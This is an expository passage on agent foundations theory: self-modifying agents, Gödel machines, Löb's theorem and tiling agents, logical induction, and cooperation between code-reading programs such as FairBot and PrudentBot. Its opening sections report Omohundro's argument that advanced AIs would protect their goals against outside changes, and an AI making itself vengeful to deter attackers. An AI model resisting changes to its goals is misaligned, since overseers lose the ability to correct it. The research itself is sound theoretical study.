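An agent that knows it is part of the world can also try to change itself. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues had imagined an AI that might make a million changes to its own code, and whose makers would want the last version to pursue the same goals as the first. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all million changes. For a 99% chance, the risk from each change would have to be one in a hundred million.

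### Why an agent might protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals unless their designers took steps to prevent it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short version he gave at a conference, includes the example of an AI that loves books. It should resist an arsonist who tries to give it the goal of burning them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill.

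Omohundro thought it was hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves. An AI programmed with a revulsion to editing its own code might build a separate program to do the editing for it. For this reason, theorists usually treat self-modification and building a successor as one problem.

He allowed three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, such as keeping them set to zero for as long as possible. It might delete parts of a very long goal description that it never expects to use. Or it might make itself want revenge even when taking it would harm its other goals, and let others see this to deter them from attacking. He credited the last exception to Shulman and called all three odd cases. But deterrence could matter to any AI whose code others can inspect, and the desire for revenge might remain long after the threat had gone.

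The main objection is that the argument assumes a particular kind of agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagined a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its goal with one that gives full marks whatever happens. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

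| Type of agent | Does it foresee how the change will affect its behaviour? | Which goal does it judge by? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Yes | The goal it will have later | Types the command, to get full marks for ever |
| Ignorant | No | Its present goal | Sees no harm in the command, so it may type it |
| Realistic | Yes | Its present goal | Keeps its goal, because otherwise it would stop trying to win |

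Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent following any of its best policies makes no change to itself that matters, even if it could make any change at any time. Earlier work had shown only that at least one of those policies leaves the agent unchanged.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds the condition that the goal must not favour rewriting, and points out that common learning methods fail the other conditions. *Model-free* agents learn which actions bring reward without modelling the future, so they never use their present goal to compare possible futures. Q-learning, a well-known method, estimates the value of each action as if the agent will choose optimally afterwards, so it ignores how a rewrite would change the agent's later choices.

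Omohundro expected such differences to disappear as systems improved themselves. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until it ran out of fuel, so it has a reason to become more consistent. His argument is plausible for an agent that already judges its rewrites by what they will achieve, but whether an agent does this is the point in question. His conclusion is therefore safest when limited to agents that plan ahead using their present goals.

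Even those agents might make mistakes. The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always find the best policy given their beliefs, but a real program would have to work out what its successor was going to do.

### Rewriting only after a proof

One strict answer is to demand a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, and it works like this:

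1. The program starts with an ordinary method for solving problems and a *proof searcher*. It also contains axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, what its makers know about the environment, and its utility function, which counts the cost of computing time.
2. The proof searcher tests short programs that write proofs. These can also propose a rewrite.
3. The searcher looks for a proof of this statement, where U is expected utility:

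U(run the rewrite now) > U(keep the present code and go on searching)

4. If it finds one in time, it hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that waiting for another rewrite would be worse, which is why Schmidhuber called these rewrites globally optimal.

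The machine has to skip any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, because humans could not do much either where no proof exists. In 2006 he wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that nobody had yet built a practical version.

Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher is an advantage only if the rewrites it approves are improvements. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but strictly it needs more, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. To approve a successor that will rely on the same axioms, the machine would have to prove that everything provable from them is true.

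### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed why that is impossible. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". You might expect T to prove □P → P, or "if T proves P, then P is true", for every statement P. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove that its proofs of P are reliable only when it can already prove P. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to "T does not prove that 0 = 1", which T could prove only if it also proved that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

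The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about T:

- (a) If T proves a statement, T also proves that it does, because checking a proof is just a calculation.
- (b) T proves that if it proves both A → B and A, then it proves B.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A, which is fact (a) stated inside the system.

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any P, the method gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P. The argument then runs:

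1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Because of how L was built, T proves L → (□L → P).
3. By (a) and (b), T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. By (c), T proves □L → □□L. Putting this together with step 3, T proves □L → □P.
5. From steps 1 and 4, T proves □L → P.
6. But L is equivalent to □L → P, so T proves L.
7. By (a), T proves □L. With step 5, this means that T proves P.

### The obstacle

Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted an agent that could approve successors of its own design without end, like identical tiles covering a floor. Suppose an agent has a goal G and takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule:

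1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves b → G. So it knows that □(b → G) will be true of anything the successor does.
2. To approve the successor, it needs b → G itself.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that only if it already proves b → G.

The agent can therefore approve only actions it has checked for itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that is smarter or will know more. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a theory of trust should work even when an agent cannot predict what its successor will do. Such an agent has to rely on general facts about how the successor makes decisions.

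An agent could approve a successor that used a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on upwards. An agent using T₅ can trust a successor using T₄, which can trust one using T₃. After five rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and cannot approve another successor of this kind. Starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ would only delay this, and each version would be able to prove less than the one before it, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the AI.

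### Ways round it and what they cost

Adding the axiom "everything T proves is true" to T itself doesn't help, because by Löb's theorem a system with such an axiom about itself proves every statement, true or false. Herreshoff found an endless sequence of systems in which each proves the next one reliable, so agents never run out of systems for their successors. But agents that use these systems can fall into what MIRI researchers call the *procrastination paradox*.

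Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody presses a button, today or on any later day, and may take any action that it can prove will lead to this. It considers leaving the job to tomorrow's version, which follows the same rule. Tomorrow's version will act only if it has proved that its action leads to somebody pressing the button. If today's agent can trust that proof, it has proved that doing nothing today is acceptable. If every later version reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button, although every version has "proved" that somebody will. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that in one model based on formal logic, naive designs either allow this endless delay or run into Löb's theorem.

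*Parametric polymorphism* avoids both problems for some goals. All the agents use one system, which includes an unspecified whole number κ and a limited kind of trust. Roughly, if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, the agent may assume the same statement about κ − 1. This is sound because when κ is 0 the rule adds nothing, when κ is 1 it relies only on what holds at 0, and so on.

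Suppose an agent needs to prove that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. It checks the first step directly. Its successor will act only after proving that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps, and the agent can rely on that proof for κ − 1 of them. This covers all κ steps, so the agent can approve the successor, which can then approve its own successor in the same way.

This works well when the goal is to avoid something, but is less useful when the agent has to get something done. The agent's proof has to hold even if κ is 0, when it cannot trust its successor at all, so it needs a fully checked plan for pressing the button. This prevents it from putting the job off forever, but also from leaving it to a cleverer version that might find a better way.

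*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* tried to extend the method to more powerful systems, but its author later found that the main construction was wrong. In the discussion of the post, a reader worried that some agent in the chain would eventually discover that κ was too small. The answer was that agents never discover anything about κ, so they can always approve another successor. According to the discussion, the simplest kind of agent accepts any action that it can prove is good enough. A more ambitious kind looks for improvements on a fallback plan, but neither looks for the best possible action.

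Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, proposed changing what the agent has to prove. The agent can't prove that its successor's actions will be safe, but it can prove that the successor will have a safety proof for each action. If the agent's rule requires only that the successor have these proofs, the agent can approve successors that follow the same rule. Payor noted that somebody had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

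The drawback is that people, not the agent, have to take the last step from "T proves this is safe" to "this is safe". That may be acceptable, since mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic without a proof that it is reliable. But the rule gives the agent no way to decide whether a stronger system would be just as trustworthy, so it would have to keep the same logic through every rewrite.

### Acting on probable claims

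One objection is that nobody acts only on proofs. A proof about a program holds only if the axioms describe the hardware correctly, and no theorem can rule out a faulty chip. People often change how they think without proving that the change is safe. The 37% figure is a reason to think ordinary confidence might not be enough for a million rewrites, but it depends on errors being independent and on nobody being able to notice and undo them. Better testing might make either assumption false.

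Programs that rewrite themselves today rely on tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and produce a family tree of modified versions. Earlier systems mostly chose which versions to develop further by their scores on programming tests. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, and they proposed estimating the potential of whole branches of the tree instead. Testing what a program can do now doesn't show what it will become, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to close that same gap with proofs.

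Another option is to keep the AI's learning method fixed and let only its knowledge and skills grow, as a commenter suggested on *Seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski's 2024 post about tiling research. The obstacle might then matter much less, and the commenter thought such an AI might still be powerful enough to be useful. This approach would give up on unlimited self-improvement, and it works only if the AI cannot or does not want to change the fixed part or build something without it.

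Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities. An agent can consistently be 99% confident that a statement is true if its successor has proved it. This removes an obstacle to trust, but Armstrong did not prove that an agent using probabilities would trust its successors.

### Trust without proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) divides an agent's life into moments, one for each decision. One moment *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A way of deciding *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones. CDT fails this test, because a CDT agent that expects Newcomb's problem prefers to rewrite itself as Son-of-CDT. The definition of trust also covers a person deciding whether to trust an AI, and an AI that is content to let people correct it.

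Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that the world is *fair*, meaning that results depend only on outward behaviour. Suppose a robot could solder its own circuits today so that it refuses a certain request tomorrow. It could instead pretend to solder them and still refuse the request. Both plans involve the same outward behaviour, so they are equally good. Every policy that involves rewriting has an equally good alternative of this kind, so a UDT 1.1 agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself.

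They found this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust, and because real agents can't plan their whole lives this way. So they turned to UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, which chooses one response at a time without knowing how it will choose the others.

Dai's example of the two copies showed that UDT 1.0 can coordinate badly with itself, and this can happen even when one plan is clearly best. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and is then told to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red too. An agent with this weakness would have good reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1, so any theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

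In the most interesting result, the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not what it will do. Under several assumptions, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. One assumption is fairness, another rules out problems like the two buttons, and a third is that each rewrite can change the agent's response to only one situation. The third is a severe limit, because an AI that redesigned itself would change its responses to many situations at once.

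The agent must also know or overestimate how good its best later choice will be, without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, allows for errors in this estimate. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice, a rewrite can look better than it is by at most the size of that error. For the agent to trust itself fully in the end, the error has to shrink towards zero for all possible rewrites together as the agent learns.

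These agents also need sensible initial beliefs, because UDT uses its prior to judge every policy. A program that has had little time to think may start with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, including about what its own code will do. Demski and colleagues want such a program to benefit from thinking longer, and they illustrate this with a version of the counterfactual mugging. In this version, Omega asks for $10 on heads, and the reward on tails is $100. The coin is biased by an unknown amount, and you see some practice tosses first.

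Suppose Omega predicts what you would do after the particular practice tosses you saw. If those tosses lead you to give heads a probability of q, a policy of paying is worth 100(1 − q) − 10q dollars on average, so paying is better if q is below 10/11. But if Omega considers what you would do after every possible set of practice tosses, it is better to ignore the ones you saw and pay, because the coin is fair on average. UDT follows the better policy in both cases, using the evidence in the first and ignoring it in the second.

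Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking as it would treat the result of a coin flip, so that bad early beliefs would do less damage. They don't yet know how to do this. A coin flip gives the agent a clear piece of evidence, but thinking for longer changes its beliefs without any new observation. An agent using UDT needs some way to describe that change before it can choose a policy for it.

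## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

An agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it has not yet worked out. For example, no computer can reach the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, so a sensible person would put the probability that it is a 7 at about 10%. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about statements that logic has already settled but that the agent has not had time to work out. Standard probability theory does not allow for it.

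### Why the rules demand every theorem

By one law of probability, if A logically implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applied this law to the claim that a particular digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so you must be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument requires you to be certain that the digit is not a 7. The law therefore permits only 100% or 0%, and rules out assigning 10% to a digit you haven't computed. An agent that obeys the law has to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

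The usual argument for these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book. But suppose you will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. Anyone who knew the digit could take your money without risk, by buying if it is a 7 and selling if not. To be safe you would have to know the digit yourself, so the argument sets a standard that no real thinker can meet.

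More computing power would not be enough. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, proved that no program can calculate a probability for every statement of arithmetic if the probabilities must obey the usual laws and give every theorem 100%. Roughly, such a program would let you do the following:

1. List all the statements of arithmetic, and start with none of them accepted.
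2. Take the next statement. Calculate the probability that it is true together with everything accepted so far, and do the same for its negation. At least one of these is above zero, so accept the first one that you find to be above zero.
3. Repeat for ever. The accepted statements never contradict the axioms or each other, because a contradiction has probability zero.

This would answer every question in arithmetic consistently with the axioms, and Gödel's work shows that no program can do that.

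UDT relied on such probabilities. In Yudkowsky's bet with twenty copies, accepting was worth −$20 in advance only because the agent gave each value of a binary digit of pi a credence of one half. A logically omniscient agent would already have known the digit. It would also have known what its own program would return, so it would have had nothing to decide. *Towards a New Decision Theory* called logical uncertainty an open problem. Dai was not sure that an agent should maximise expected utility when its uncertainty is mathematical, and described that part of the theory as a temporary placeholder. UDT's formula did not determine a choice until someone specified what numbers the "mathematical intuition" subroutine should return.

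### Finite lists and random theories

In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed judging an agent only by the statements it is considering. The agent assigns probabilities to a finite list of statements and their combinations. These probabilities have to respect only the logical connections that the agent can work out within the list. Someone who considers only the ten possible values of the digit, and knows that exactly one is correct, can give each 10%. If the list grows to include steps of the calculation, the probabilities may have to change.

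This allows 10%, but consistency on a short list would also allow 91% for 7 and 1% for each other digit. A programmer following the proposal therefore still wouldn't know which numbers to use.

Demski's prior, published in 2012, does fix the numbers, and it covers every statement in a formal language. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in a theory built at random:

1. Start with some axioms, such as those of arithmetic.
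2. Draw a statement at random, with short statements more likely than long ones.
3. Add it if it is consistent with everything in the theory so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat for ever.

The finished theory is consistent and decides every statement, so the probabilities obey all the usual laws, and the digit's probability is back to 0% or 100%. However, no program can carry out step 3 in general, so a computer has to approximate the prior by accepting statements provisionally and removing them when it finds a contradiction. The approximations eventually get the digit right, but their earlier probabilities may not be sensible. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a method that is consistent only in the limit could give 100% to two incompatible claims about a calculation until the calculation finishes.

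Demski's prior also lacks a property Gaifman proposed in 1964, that an agent should approach certainty about a true generalisation as it sees more examples. Suppose a program never halts, but the axioms cannot prove this. Some of the random theories will include the false statement that it halts, so the probability that it runs for ever stays below 100%, however long anyone watches it run.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) turned a list of desired properties into technical requirements and showed that some probability assignments meet all of them. But Demski and Will Sawin proved in 2013 that no program can approximate the prior recommended in that paper. More generally, no method that a computer can approximate is both consistent in the limit and certain of every true generalisation in Gaifman's sense.

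### Probabilities about probabilities

An agent that plans ahead also needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, and some of these statements are paradoxical. Let X be the statement "the probability of X is below 50%". If an agent knows it gives X a probability of 40%, it should be certain that X is true, and if it knows it gives X a probability of 70%, it should be certain that X is false.

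In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to live with such statements. They assigned a probability to every statement in a language that includes a symbol, P, for those same probabilities. For any statement φ and any fractions a and b, they required that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

This rules out every value for X except exactly 50%. The agent is then certain that its probability for X lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, and within any narrower range around 50%, but it is only 50% sure that the value is below 50%. It avoids the paradox because it knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but never exactly.

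The four proved that such probabilities exist, but their proof doesn't show how to calculate them. The probabilities also obey all the usual laws, so the statement about the digit of pi again gets 0% or 100%. The result suggested that probabilities might avoid some of the problems that Löb's theorem causes for proofs, but it did not describe an agent with limited time to think.

### A market in mathematical statements

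Garrabrant and colleagues, working at MIRI, kept the idea behind Dutch books but considered only bets that an opponent with limited computing power could find. They treated an agent's probabilities as prices in a market that runs day after day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The set-up has these parts:

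- A *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
- The *market* gives every statement a price each day.
- A *trader* is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, depending on the prices so far. It must run in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time on day n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³.

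A trader has a possible net worth on day n for each way of marking statements true or false that fits the theorems published by then and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains have no limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. A market that allows this is not a logical inductor.

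*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that paying out on shares when a proof appears would create a market in what is provable. If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove a statement, shares in it and in its negation would both be worthless, and the two probabilities would not add up to 1. Under the rule described above, a trader can profit even from statements that nobody will settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and once "A or B" is published they are together worth at least $10.

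The rules also require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Otherwise a trader could buy X whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

That makes it possible to build a logical inductor for any deductive process:

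1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and take one more of them into account each day.
2. Give each one limited budgets and scale down its trades, with less weight for traders further down the list. Combine them all into a single "trading firm".
3. Each day, search for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Make the permitted gains shrink fast enough for their total to stay limited.

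The firm contains a small copy of every trader on the list, so if any of them could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too. Step 3 prevents the firm from exploiting the market, so no trader on the list can.

### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the market lacked some good property. For example, if the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Prices therefore converge, and similar arguments show that the final prices obey all the laws of probability.

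A logical inductor can assign accurate probabilities to statements before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on input n would prove the nth case, but that might take far longer than n days. The inductor still learns to give the nth case a probability close to 100% by day n. If it kept pricing such cases below 99 cents, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying one share and waiting for the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. The inductor also learns that the probabilities of the three outputs should add up to 1, even when it cannot tell which output is correct.

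One series of statements about pi has the form "the 10ⁿth digit is a 7". If a tenth of these statements are true, and no permitted strategy, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a group with a different proportion, then the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues used digits even further out. The market still moves each price to $0 or $1 once the deductive process settles that digit.

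A good probability can still look bad in hindsight. Suppose one distant digit determines the truth of the first statement in a series, a second digit determines the next ten, a third the next hundred, and so on. If nobody can predict whether these digits are odd or even, 50% is the right probability for each statement. But after a hundred million true statements in a row, the market's record will look terrible. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that among statements the market gives a probability of about 80%, about 80% are true in the long run, provided that the proportion converges.

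Logical inductors also learn their own current prices, and they trust their future prices more than their present ones. For a statement like X, the price approaches 50 cents. Logical inductors can also learn about the physical world, because the final probability they give any sequence of data is at least a fixed fraction of the probability Solomonoff's prior gives it.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning. However, several of the properties hold only in the long run, which makes the count less impressive.

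### The long run and its limits

You could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any single day. So although the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is the hundredth in the series above, the theorem doesn't determine its price on day 100.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could tell you the day by which the price of any provable statement must be above a given level below $1, such as 99 cents. You could then search for a proof of a statement while also checking whether its price is below any of these levels after the deadline for that level. Prices of unprovable statements settle somewhere below $1, so one of these searches would always succeed, and you could decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

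Mercier and colleagues argue that probabilities computable only in the limit are useless in practice, because you never know how close you are. This criticism applies to a logical inductor's final prices. It is weaker against the earlier prices, which improve well before the statements are proved, although nobody knows when they will improve.

The final prices also lack Gaifman's property, for much the same reason as Demski's prior. One example is the program that never halts although the axioms cannot prove it. If the price of "it halts" fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but its shares could be worth any amount, because the axioms never rule out that the program halts. The final price therefore stays above zero, and the true statement that the program never halts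 gets a probability below 1.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) called the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)". It has to search for prices that defeat all the traders on an ever-growing list at once. It also has no way to direct its computation to particular statements, whereas an agent making a choice needs good probabilities for the few statements that matter to that choice.

The most important gap for UDT is that logical induction does not supply logical counterfactuals. An agent might try to judge an output Y using the probabilities it assigns conditional on its program returning Y. In a logical inductor, this amounts to adding "the program returns Y" to the axioms. If the program returns something else, the deductive process eventually refutes the added axiom. Traders' shares then have no consistent value, so no trader can count as exploiting the market, and the logical induction criterion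 allows any conditional probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm's performance on such impossible suppositions "interesting but unclear".

Some recent theory, such as that of Meulemans and colleagues, relies on reflective oracles instead of logical induction. However, *Math for AI safety*, a survey from September 2026, suggests a use for logical induction in a program that can read an opponent's code and has to predict whether the opponent will cooperate. A search for a proof either succeeds within its time limit or fails, whereas a logical inductor would give the program a probability to act on while the search is still running.

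## Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code

Suppose two people each write a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. As before, each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 3 and the other gets 0, so defecting scores 1 more whatever the other program does. But a program that can read its opponent's code can base its move on that code.

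### Cooperating only with an exact copy

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. (Standard techniques let a program refer to its own full text.) Later writers called it *CliqueBot*. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result and defined a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because each player gets 2, while a player who submitted a different program would face a CliqueBot that defects and get at most 1.

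This cooperation is very fragile. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the two programs will defect against each other if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't affect what it does, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The players could give their programs a list of acceptable opponents, but then people have to do all the reasoning in advance, and the programs will defect against any harmless program left off the list.

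### FairBot

A more flexible program would work out what its opponent will do. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, researchers developed one that does this using mathematical proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it *FairBot*. It cooperates if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

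It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither seems able to go first. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate, using Löb's theorem, the same result that stops an agent from trusting its successor's proofs. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1, and let □ mean "the axioms prove". The argument runs:

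1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B, and FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A. This follows from their code, so the axioms prove □B → A and □A → B.
2. Putting these together, the axioms prove (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of each half. So the axioms prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove □P → P, they prove P. Taking P to be "A and B", they prove that both programs cooperate.
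5. So the proof that each FairBot needs exists, and both cooperate.

These steps do not require the two programs to have the same text. The programs can be in different languages and even use different axioms, provided that both sets of axioms are strong enough to prove the steps.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with *CooperateBot*, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault and gave a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

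Their improved program, *PrudentBot*, cooperates only if it passes two checks:

- The axioms of arithmetic prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The same axioms, plus an axiom saying that they are consistent, prove that the opponent defects against *DefectBot*, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second check, and FairBot passes only because of the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If the axioms of arithmetic contradicted each other, they would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to assume that the axioms are consistent.

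The table shows what the program on the left gets against each opponent:

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against every opponent here, and it needs the second check to do so. Suppose a program considers only proofs about how its opponent treats it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must treat them alike.

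No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that punishes it. Barasz and colleagues' TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. They thought such opponents were unlikely to arise naturally but could not find a satisfactory definition of "best" that excluded them.

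### Proofs of limited length

A search through all possible proofs may never end, so these agents are really logical formulas. Critch limited FairBot to proofs of at most k characters and had it defect if it found none. Most people expect two such programs to run out of space, each trying to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none answered correctly at first.

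Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Suppose the axioms prove that, for every k, a statement p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows quickly enough (for an efficient proof system, faster than the logarithm of k), then the axioms prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself, and let f(k) be k. The condition holds because FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof. Two copies of FairBot therefore cooperate when their limit is large enough.

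Trying every string in alphabetical order would take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, answered that programs can try likely proofs first. If the known proof is at the top of the list, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. The paper left open how differently the two programs could be written before this stopped working.

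They also studied the reverse of FairBot, called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. The same theorem shows that, with a large enough limit, two CUPODs each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. This happens even though CUPOD seems nicer than FairBot, since it never takes advantage of a cooperator.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when FairBot plays CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, provided the proof system treats the two moves symmetrically. The question had been open for several years. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot gives CUPOD, and the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Swapping the words in both programs therefore reverses both moves. But it also just exchanges the two players, so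 FairBot and CUPOD must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a bounded proof search. Before cooperating with a bounded FairBot, it has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail. That proof may have to be longer than any of the proofs in FairBot's search. Duclaux and colleagues traced several unresolved match-ups to the same open question of whether the proof system can prove in about n characters that it has no contradiction of length n.

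Critch thought that bounded FairBots challenge CDT. If two of them print their moves at the same moment in separate rooms, printing "defect" would have no effect on the other machine, so by CDT's standard each one misses a chance to get 3 instead of 2. Critch replied that getting 3 is logically impossible, because FairBot cooperates only when its opponent provably does. A defender of CDT can accept this and still explain why someone would submit FairBot. The choice of program comes before the opponent reads it and helps to cause the opponent's move, just as installing a one-boxing rule at 7am affects a scan at 8am.

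### Running the opponent instead

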